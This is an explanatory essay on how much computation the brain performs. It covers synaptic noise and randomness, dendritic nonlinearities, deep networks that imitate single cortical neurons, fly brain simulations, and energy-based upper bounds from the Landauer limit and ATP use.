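Failed releases may be a way to save energy. William Levy and Robert Baxter argued in 2002 that a neuron with thousands of inputs gathers more information than its own spikes can pass on, so it can afford to lose many of those inputs. They derived a formula for the failure rate that gives the best return on energy:

failure rate ≈ 4^(−H)

H is the largest number of bits the neuron's output can carry in one short interval. For a neuron that fires in 5 percent of intervals, H is 0.29 bits and the best failure rate is about 67 percent, a realistic rate for a cortical synapse.

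Measurements at another synapse fit the same general idea. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the connection from the retina to the thalamus, and reports that a larger response to each spike would have carried more information there, but that the natural size carries the most information per unit of energy. Rusakov and colleagues likewise conclude that noisy synapses transmit more total information only under restricted conditions, but more information per release under broader ones. The calculations are still simplified. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* points out that earlier ones left out the way synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use.

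If saving energy is the whole explanation, a computer has no reason to copy the failures. In other proposals, randomness contributes to the computation itself. For example, noise can help a neuron detect a signal too weak to reach its firing threshold. If the threshold is 10 millivolts above the resting voltage and the signal raises the voltage by at most 8, a noiseless neuron never fires. With a couple of millivolts of noise, it fires occasionally, mostly at the signal's peaks, so its spikes reveal the signal's rhythm. Researchers have found effects of this kind in the senses of crayfish, sharks and crickets, and in human balance.

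Randomness can also help a system learn. Gaines (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Stochastic Neuromorphic Computing*, recalls building a simple learning machine in 1964 whose weights could take only certain fixed values. When it rounded each adjustment to the nearest value, it could cycle through the same weights without finding a solution that existed. When it rounded at random, it found the solution. For example, suppose the weights are whole numbers and the right adjustment is 0.3. Ordinary rounding gives 0 every time, so the weight never changes. Random rounding gives 1 with a probability of 30 percent and 0 otherwise, so the weight moves by 0.3 on average. Engineers still use this method to train neural networks with low-precision numbers.

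The most ambitious proposal is that the brain uses random firing to represent uncertainty. Suppose an animal sees a shape in the fog that has a 70 percent chance of being a predator. A neuron that stands for "predator" could be active 70 percent of the time. The combined activity of this neuron and others at any moment would be one guess about the scene, and likelier guesses would appear more often. Statisticians call this sampling, and they use it on ordinary computers when calculating the probabilities exactly would take too long.

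Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, proved that a network of simplified spiking neurons can do this. Each neuron represents a yes-or-no variable, which counts as "yes" for a fixed time after the neuron fires. The neuron's voltage has to equal the log-odds of "yes", given the current state of all the other neurons:

voltage = ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

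A voltage of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 percent, and a voltage of 2 to about 88 percent. In the simplest case, each neuron gets the right voltage just by adding up its weighted inputs, but this requires the connection between any two neurons to be equally strong in both directions, which isn't generally true of real synapses. Buesing and colleagues suggest that dendrites or additional neurons could handle more complicated cases.

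The original model was also slow, because it had only one neuron for each variable. If each sample lasts 20 milliseconds, estimating a probability to within about 10 percentage points takes 25 independent samples, or half a second. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* (Legenstein and Maass, 2014) solved this by using a group of neurons for each variable, so the network collects many samples at once.

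These are proofs about what such networks could do, but nobody has shown that the brain works this way. If it does, some of the apparent repetition is useful. For example, 25 neurons that seem to carry the same noisy message could be 25 samples that together show how uncertain the animal should be. A computer could perhaps store that probability as one number, but it might also have to sample when many variables depend on one another.

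### Replacing chance with arithmetic

An ordinary program can produce numbers that look random without any real randomness. A small generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, and then 1 again. Practical generators use much larger numbers and take so long to repeat that no program will ever reach that point. Their output is called pseudorandom because anyone who knows the starting number, or seed, can reproduce it.

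The noise in Nolte and colleagues' model was pseudorandom, so they could rerun the model with exactly the same noise. Generating such noise takes a modest amount of computation. Ten operations for every spike at every synapse would fit within Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic operation, although generators mostly use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't strictly count as FLOP. Real randomness can come from a circuit that measures electrical noise, and many processors include such a circuit.

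The computer also doesn't have to reproduce any particular sequence of random events. A brain that received the same stimulus twice would not produce the same spikes, so it would be unreasonable to require a copy to do so. The copy only needs to behave in the same ways with the same probabilities. If a neuron responds to a flash with no spike 60 percent of the time, one spike 30 percent of the time and two spikes 10 percent of the time, the simulated neuron should do the same over many trials. The copy must also match how often neurons fire together, because two neurons that each fire half the time but never together behave differently from two that fire independently.

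A simulation needs far less detail if it can replace random molecular movements with random draws. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest figure, 10⁴³ FLOP/s, was for a program that follows single molecules and their random movements. If those movements matter only because they make a synapse release transmitter 30 percent of the time, one random draw can replace them all. If past activity also changes the molecules in ways that alter those odds, the program would have to track those changes too.

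Computer scientists ask more generally whether random choices ever let a program solve a problem much faster. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in a reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in a reasonable time by a program that may make random choices and give a wrong answer up to a third of the time. Running the program repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as needed.

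Most complexity theorists expect P and BPP to be the same, partly because deterministic methods have repeatedly matched random ones. For decades, the fast tests for whether a number is prime, with proven limits on their chance of error, relied on random choices. In 2002, three Indian computer scientists found a fast deterministic test.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of a related result, L = BPL, which Scott Aaronson discussed in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*. L and BPL are like P and BPP, except that the program has very little working memory. For an input of a million bits, it may use only some fixed multiple of 20 bits, since the base-two logarithm of a million is roughly 20. The proof shows that random choices don't enlarge the set of problems such a program can solve. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists this result and a deterministic method for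 factoring polynomials over prime fields, another task for which the standard fast methods used random choices. Fortnow's list of results in theoretical computer science, dated 7 October, does not include a proof that P = BPP.

L = BPL does not change any estimate for the brain. A brain has far more memory than the theorem allows, and the theorem does not specify how many extra steps the deterministic program may take. Even a proof that P = BPP would allow a slowdown from, say, a million steps to a million squared. If P and BPP differ, a computer with a source of real randomness could still run the faster programs. The practical success of pseudorandom numbers is better evidence that a digital machine does not need the brain's noise.

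### Multiplying with random pulses

Some engineers build randomness into the arithmetic itself. Gaines invented one such method, stochastic computing, in the 1960s, inspired by the irregular pulses of neurons. It represents a number between 0 and 1 by how often pulses occur in a random stream. To multiply two numbers, the machine sends their streams through an AND gate, one of the simplest logic circuits, which outputs a pulse only when both inputs have one.

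For example, the stream 1011010110 has pulses in six of its ten places and represents 0.6. The stream 1101000101 has five and represents 0.5. Both have a pulse in the first, fourth and eighth places, so the output is 1001000100, which represents 0.3. The method works only if the streams are independent. Two identical streams for 0.6 would give 0.6, not 0.36.

The multiplier is tiny, but its answers are imprecise. Ten pulses happened to give exactly 0.3 here, but with 100 random pulses the standard deviation is still 0.046, by the same calculation as for the 100 synapses. Halving the error, which adds one bit of precision, takes four times as many pulses. A chip with a million of these gates, each handling a billion pulses a second, would perform 10¹⁵ gate operations per second, but the number of useful multiplications would depend on the precision required. In the table, an answer is precise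 to a given number of bits when its standard deviation is one step on a scale with that many bits.

| Precision of the answer (bits) | Pulses per multiplication | Multiplications per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 8 | 14,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | 3.5 million | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 16 | 900 million | 1 × 10⁶ |

Counting a synaptic operation as one FLOP has a similar problem. If the brain represented numbers only by random pulses and its tasks needed 8-bit answers, 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second would be equivalent to only about 7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications per second. That figure is probably much too low, since the brain seems to need fewer bits and its synapses don't all carry the same few signals. But the conversion rate depends on the code the brain uses, which neuroscientists haven't settled.

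Interest in random hardware has revived with neural networks. In October 2025, the start-up Extropic published a design for a chip whose transistors produce random bits with adjustable probabilities, so that it can sample directly. From an analysis of the design rather than measurements of a finished chip, the company estimated that such a chip could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test with about 10,000 times less energy. The natural rating for this kind of hardware is samples per second, and its equivalent in FLOP/s depends on how efficiently a digital program could produce the same samples.

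Ordinary AI chips already run programs that behave randomly. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one by a pseudorandom draw. In a model that uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each word or piece of a word, choosing among 100,000 possibilities adds less than 0.001% to the computation.

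## How much one neuron computes

The synapse-counting formula assumes that a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A device that works this way can't compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or" (XOR), which requires it to fire when exactly one of two inputs is active. Each input alone would have to push the total to the threshold, but then both together would push it even further, and the device would fire when it shouldn't. No choice of weights avoids this, so artificial networks of such units need at least two layers to compute XOR.

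Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) found that a single dendrite in the human cortex can respond in an XOR-like way. They recorded from pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. The dendrites produced their own electrical pulses, carried by calcium ions. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, these pulses are largest when the stimulus only just reaches the threshold, and they shrink as it gets stronger. Either of two inputs alone can therefore set off a large pulse, while both together set off a weak one or none. The cell as a whole doesn't necessarily compute XOR. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, describes the cell body's response as an ordinary "or", meaning that it fires when either or both inputs are active.

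A computer can calculate XOR in five operations. It adds X and Y, subtracts 1, replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, doubles it, and subtracts that from the original sum. The discovery shows that a neuron computes more than a weighted sum, but the dendrites would have to do a great deal of this kind of computation to change the FLOP/s estimate much.

### Local spikes and NMDA receptors

Inputs to a dendrite can interact even without a local spike. An excitatory synapse pulls the branch's voltage towards roughly 0 millivolts, and the current through it is proportional to the difference between the two voltages. If a neighbouring synapse has already raised the branch from −70 to −50 millivolts, that difference falls from 70 to 50, and the synapse delivers 29 percent less current. Two inputs on one branch can therefore have less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

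NMDA receptors, which sit at most excitatory synapses in the cortex, do the opposite. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel, and it leaves as the voltage rises. Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens (1990) described the unblocked share of the channels with this equation:

unblocked share = 1 ÷ (1 + [Mg] × e^(−γV) ÷ 3.57)

V is the voltage in millivolts, [Mg] is the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre, and γ sets how steeply the share rises with voltage. When [Mg] is 1 and γ is 0.08, the share is about 1 percent at −70 millivolts, 13 percent at −40 and 42 percent at −20.

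A synapse with NMDA receptors lets in more current once its neighbours have raised the voltage, and that current raises the voltage further. If enough synapses on a branch are active within a few tens of milliseconds, this feedback produces a local pulse called an NMDA spike. The effect of an input therefore depends on which other synapses are active, where they are and when they are active.

*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring a neuron's complexity by how many NMDA spikes it can produce at once without them interfering with each other. In simulations, human neurons near the surface of the cortex could produce about 25, and rat neurons 14. Dendritic spikes also seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites rat recordings by Moore and colleagues (2017) in which dendrites produced spikes five times as often as cell bodies did during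 sleep, and ten times as often while the rats explored.

A simple way to model dendrites is to split the neuron into subunits. Each subunit adds up its own inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, and the cell body does the same with the subunits' outputs. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues (2003) found that a two-layer model of this kind explained 94 percent of the variance in a detailed simulated neuron's responses, compared with 82 percent for a one-layer model.

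The subunits needn't add much computation. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 additions and one nonlinear function, which he counts as 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten subunits raises the total to 1,120. Since dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more subunits than inputs, so on these assumptions the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

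However, this example compares the two models at a single time step. A program that has to update 100 subunits every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs about 1,100 FLOP per millisecond. That is roughly 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, about the same as with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and at the top of Carlsmith's range.

### A deep network that imitates one neuron

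The evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), which investigates how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one cortical neuron. The neuron was simulated on a computer, using an existing model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex (the cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface). The model reproduces the cell's branching shape and has 12 kinds of ion channel.

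Beniaguev and colleagues sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated dendrites and recorded the voltage and spikes at the cell body. They gave a network the same input and trained it to predict, for each millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. They had first tested the method on a simple integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit imitated that neuron well.

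The layer-5 cell was far harder to match. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, and a good match took seven layers of 128 units each. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, an article from the group's own research centre, ELSC, puts the size at 600 to 900 artificial neurons per biological neuron.

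Each network's score is its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the seven-layer network scored 0.9911.

At the cut-off Beniaguev and colleagues used to turn the network's ratings into spikes, it gave false alarms in only 0.2 percent of the milliseconds when the neuron was silent. But the neuron fired only about once a second, so about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds were silent, and the network gave about two false alarms for every real spike. Some of these may be near misses, since a prediction that is one millisecond off counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

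NMDA receptors accounted for most of the depth the network needed. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, with an AUC of 0.9913. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so other mechanisms in the dendrites also contributed. Four hidden units were enough to imitate a single simulated branch with only nine NMDA synapses. One of the four responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

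Carlsmith worked out how many FLOP/s the seven-layer network needs. It has 1,278 inputs, and each unit looks back over 35 milliseconds:

- first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-adds
- other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-adds

The total is about 9.2 million multiply-adds per millisecond. At two FLOP each, that is 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, 20,000 times the upper end of Carlsmith's range.

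This total is partly a result of the scaling, which treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, even the cerebellum's small granule cells. Applying the per-neuron figure to only the cortex's neurons, of which there are about 16 billion, gives 3 × 10²⁰.

The network is also wasteful. The simulated neuron received at most about 16,000 spikes a second, so the network uses more than a million FLOP per spike, compared with 1 to 100 in Carlsmith's estimate. At that rate, only about 16 of the 1,278 inputs are active in any millisecond, so nearly all of the first layer's multiplications are by zero. A program that skipped them would need less than half as many FLOP in total.

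Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because a much smaller one might exist that their training didn't find. But the figure of 2 × 10²¹ leaves out learning, and a more realistic model of the neuron could be harder to imitate. The network also runs several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it copies, so simulating the dendrites directly would give an even higher figure.

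### The Functional Complexity Index

The same group has since turned the method into a way of comparing neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, kept the network the same size and measured how well it could imitate different cells. The network has three layers of 128 units. The worse its predictions, the higher the cell's Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

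FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is always 2. The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999, 0.5 for an AUC of 0.99, and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

Aizenbud and colleagues simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex in each species. They took the cells' shapes from earlier reconstructions of real neurons, ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell, and adjusted the input so that every cell fired about once a second. The average index was 0.380 for the human neurons and 0.224 for the rat neurons. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where the group released its trained networks, lists all 24 scores. The lowest human score, 0.315, is above the highest rat score, 0.251.

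The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons, so the network ranks a silent millisecond above one with a spike about twice as often for a human neuron. That doesn't mean the human neuron does twice as much computation. The index can't be converted into FLOP/s, because the same network, with the same number of FLOP/s, imitates all 24 cells.

Aizenbud and colleagues compared the score with 58 measurements of the cells' shapes to find out what raises it. The best single predictor was the total surface area of the dendrites, which accounted for 74 percent of the variation. The number of branches between forks accounted for only 29 percent. But the simulations put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so larger cells generally received more inputs, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of surface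 area from the effect of more inputs.

Synapses mattered too, since giving every cell rat synapses made the gap between the species much smaller, though it didn't disappear. In these models, human synapses differ from rat synapses mainly in that they let in more current and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Either feature alone raised a cell's score slightly, while both together raised it a lot. Aizenbud and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence about human synapses, a 2022 study by Guilherme Testa-Silva and others that found a high threshold for NMDA spikes in human neurons.

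The index leaves out several things that could matter. The simulated dendrites had no voltage-sensitive channels apart from the NMDA receptors, because researchers lack data on some of these channels in human cells (Dolan, 2026, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing*). The simulations therefore omit the calcium pulses that Gidon's group discovered, even in the human neurons, where they might add the most complexity. The index also doesn't measure how a neuron learns or how its complexity affects the network around it. The scores depend on the network used for comparison, although the ranking of the cells stayed almost the same when some of them were tested with two-layer and seven-layer networks.

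A more basic problem is that a neuron can be hard to predict without doing anything useful. A cell that fired at random, regardless of its inputs, would reduce the AUC to 0.5 and have an index of 1.35, more than three times the highest human score. This doesn't affect the comparison of the 24 cells, because their synapses respond the same way every time. But real synapses often fail to release transmitter, so anyone measuring the index in living cells would have to separate complexity from noise.

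AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of*, a press release from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, claims more than the study showed. It describes human neurons as more complex than those of "other mammals", but the study compared them only with rat neurons. It also suggests that a neuron could do something like telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but the simulated neurons in the preprint received only random input and had no task.

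Carlsmith makes a similar point about the seven-layer network. Even if it takes a deep network to predict a neuron, the neuron may not be able to do everything a deep network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that forecasts it.

### A much smaller imitation

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a far smaller model that matched the data from the layer-5 neuron. The original network stores nothing from one step to the next, so it has to process earlier inputs again. The new model, called the ELM neuron, stores values that fade at different rates, much as the voltage and chemical concentrations in a real neuron do. Every millisecond, a small network uses the new input and the stored values to update those values. The model needed 10 to 20 of them to predict the spikes accurately.

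An even smaller version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes only the totals to the small network. It reached the same standard, an AUC of 0.991, with 8,104 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the original network.

The FLOP/s figures in the table are rough estimates, calculated from these sizes on the assumption that each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. They leave out smaller computations, such as tracking how each synaptic input fades. Spieler and colleagues used the LSTM, a standard type of network with a memory, for comparison.

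| Model of the layer-5 neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

All the rows describe the same biology, but the estimate falls by a factor of more than 1,000 because someone found a more efficient program. If only the cortex's 16 billion neurons need to be simulated this way, the last estimate drops to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, within a factor of three of the top of Carlsmith's range.

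Spieler and colleagues got an AUC above 0.9915 from a version of Branch-ELM with only 5,329 parameters, and a later model may do better. The saving depends on knowing how the synapses are arranged. When the model grouped inputs that weren't neighbours on the dendrite, its predictions got worse. It also needed a nonlinear step to combine the branches, which supports the claim that dendrites do more than add up their inputs, but its small size undermines the claim that copying them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.

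The standard of accuracy may be too strict as well. Both models had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, but a real neuron with unreliable synapses can't always repeat its own spikes that precisely. Carlsmith also cites a 2018 study by Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues, who gave a simulated neuron input patterns like those in a living brain. A model that added up the inputs and applied a single nonlinear function predicted the simulated neuron's voltage with more than 90 percent accuracy.

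### Fly brains made of simple neurons

Some of the best evidence that simple model neurons can be enough comes from the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its whole brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 of its neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), using the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which has no dendrites. They set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses in the map, and made it excitatory or inhibitory according to the transmitter the neuron was likely to release.

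When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons in between were important for feeding. The researchers tested many of these predictions by switching neurons on or off in living flies, and most were right. The model also made useful predictions about grooming.

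Izhikevich counts five FLOP per step, so updating 125,000 such neurons every tenth of a millisecond takes about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Using a separate seven-layer network for each neuron would take more than 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, using the fly's wiring and one simple unit per neuron. A wiring map doesn't show how strong a synapse is or how quickly a neuron responds, so the researchers found those values by training the network to detect motion in videos. The units' responses agreed with recordings of real neurons from many earlier experiments, which the researchers had not used in training.

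Simple models have also worked for smaller circuits. Carlsmith describes a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the rhythm of a crab's stomach. Researchers can simulate it with one compartment per neuron. One locust neuron, which helps the animal avoid collisions, seems to multiply two signals using the physics of its dendrites. A program can reproduce the result with ordinary multiplication, without simulating the dendrites.

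None of these circuits closely resembles the human cortex. A fly neuron is much smaller than a human pyramidal cell and has far fewer synapses. Shiu's model predicts mainly which neurons respond and what their activity causes, which is easier than predicting the timing of every spike. It was tested on feeding and grooming, which are a small part of what a fly does. In Lappalainen's model, training may have compensated for details that the units lacked. Carlsmith warns that simple models may look better than they are because researchers have succeeded first with the circuits that are easiest to model.

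### Testing how much detail behaviour needs

Beniaguev and colleagues suggest teaching a real layer-5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that simple models miss something important, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the neuron might be able to do the task even if the researchers didn't know how to teach it. Even success would show only what a neuron can do in a laboratory, and the brain might never use that ability.

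A more informative experiment would compare models by the behaviour they produce. Researchers could choose a circuit that a mouse needs for some task, such as telling two textures apart with its whiskers. They would map the circuit's wiring, record its activity, and build three simulations of it. One would use neurons without dendrites, another would give each neuron a few subunits, and the third would include detailed dendrites with NMDA receptors. They would fit all three to the same recordings, then test them on new textures.

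They would also need to suppress NMDA spikes in the dendrites of living mice while leaving ordinary transmission between neurons intact. This is difficult because drugs that block NMDA receptors also weaken ordinary signals and interfere with learning. If the mice then did worse, and only the simulation with detailed dendrites could match untreated mice, an estimate for the brain would have to include the computation needed to simulate that detail. If the simulation without dendrites matched untreated mice just as well, most of the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would go towards simulating details that don't affect the animal's behavior.

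## What the brain's energy use says about its computation

Imitating each neuron with a seven-layer network would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and models that need less compute may leave out something that matters. The brain's energy use offers a way to put an upper limit on the total without knowing exactly how neurons work. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which is one part of computing.

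### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine must give off heat when it erases a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the machine resets it to 0 in both cases. Two possible starting states now lead to the same end state. But the basic laws of physics never merge two states of the world into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

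energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Carlsmith rounds this to 7 × 10²¹. Cold weather wouldn't raise the figure, because the brain has to get rid of its heat through the blood and skull, as the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020).

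Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives 1.6 × 10²² bits per second instead. He also starts from 20 watts but puts the limit at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, probably because he multiplied kT by the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693). That would give 1.29 × 10⁻²¹ joules and 1.55 × 10²² bits per second, which rounds to his figure and is 2.3 times too high.

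Even the corrected number is approximate. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Landauer's formula applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and exchanges heat with a single source. Other conditions require different formulas. The calculation also assumes that all 20 watts go to computation, although perhaps 40 percent is used for upkeep such as making proteins.

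### Why erased bits don't limit FLOP/s

An ordinary chip that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits. Even a perfect chip of this kind would do less than 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts at body temperature. Today's digital multipliers erase at least 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. So no chip of this kind could run the seven-layer networks on the brain's 20 watts.

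But a brain may not work like an ordinary chip, and it might need few erasures for a task that takes a computer many FLOP. For example, 89 and 97 are the only two primes whose product is 8,633. Going from the product to its factors loses no information, so in principle it need not erase any bits. Yet an ordinary computer needs an immense amount of arithmetic to factor a number with hundreds of digits.

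A computer can also avoid erasing bits. If it adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, nobody can tell whether it started from 3 and 5 or from 2 and 6. If it keeps the 3 as well, it can recover the 5. Charles Bennett showed how to build any computation from reversible steps like this. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards until the saved results are gone. Carlsmith reports that this takes only modest extra time and memory.

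Building reversible hardware is much harder. A V100 chip uses about a billion times the Landauer limit for each FLOP, so a reversible machine would have to be about a billion times as efficient as a V100 before the limit mattered.

A synapse may erase far fewer bits per second than the number of FLOP/s a computer needs to simulate it. Sandberg treats the two as comparable when he concludes that synapses are fairly efficient. He divides his limit among 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which allows each one 20 million irreversible operations a second. That is only 17 times the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to simulate a synapse with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

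Sandberg's other estimate is far lower. In a simple model by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf, the network loses roughly one bit of information about its earlier state with each spike. With 10¹¹ neurons each firing once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second. At the Landauer limit, this loss would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts.

### What a spike costs

Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but mostly for other reasons. Riedel and another physicist, Jared Kaplan, expected a useful step in the brain to erase at least one bit, and one FLOP to be enough to replace that step. Riedel pointed out that perception discards a great deal of information. For example, the brain has to use the trillions of photons that reach the eye to decide whether to dodge a flying rock left or right.

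The brain's parts also use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which releases about 25 kT when it breaks down. One spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 × 10⁹ of these molecules, or 6 × 10¹⁰ kT, which is nearly 90 billion times the limit for a single all-or-nothing signal. Kaplan added that diffusion, which carries transmitter across a synapse, always increases disorder and so can't be part of a reversible process.

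The ATP supply gives a tighter limit. Each ATP molecule supplies about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can use at most 2 × 10²⁰ molecules a second. If the brain needs at least one molecule to do the useful work of one FLOP, a computer would need no more than 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to replace it. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

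These hardware arguments depend on a judgement about how much useful work a molecule can do and, as Carlsmith acknowledges, barely use Landauer's principle. Simulating one ATP molecule atom by atom would take vastly more than one FLOP, so the arguments work only if the brain doesn't use most of that detail. Not every expert he consulted was sure of this. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computation, though he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are attempting.

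### Sending signals and adding them up

Most of the 20 watts may not be used for computation. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimate that computation in the human cortex uses only 0.1 watts of ATP, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. The rest of the 20 watts includes energy used by other parts of the brain, energy used to maintain cells, and heat lost in turning glucose into ATP.

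Earlier energy budgets mostly listed biological processes. Lennie's, for example, attributed 28 percent of energy use to maintaining neurons' resting voltage and 13 percent to spikes. Levy and Calvert instead divide energy use by function. They count adding up a neuron's inputs as computation, and sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter as communication. Adding up inputs uses energy because the receiving neuron then has to pump ions back out.

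The ratio of 35 depends on which energy uses count as computation. If the unit of computation is the synaptic operation, transmitter release would count too, since a synapse's weight depends partly on how much transmitter it releases. *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development*, a 2017 modelling paper that also separates the two energy uses, counts synapse maintenance as computation.

If 0.1 watts is the right figure, it equals the energy from about 10¹⁸ ATP molecules a second. By Christiano's rule of at least ten molecules per FLOP, the cortex would do the equivalent of at most 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. However, the 0.1 watts depends on a disputable boundary, and Christiano's rule is an informed guess.

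Chips also use more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much.

### The BioFlop

Some researchers conclude from the brain's low power use that computers have little chance of matching it. The physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg replied that computers then typically used 25 nanojoules per operation, so Krauss's figure implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain.

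Stiefel and Coggan made a more detailed version of the argument in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). They called for a biological counterpart to the FLOP, the "BioFlop", which they expected to involve continuous or analogue processing but didn't define. To estimate how much less efficient computers are than brains, they used a simulation from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail.

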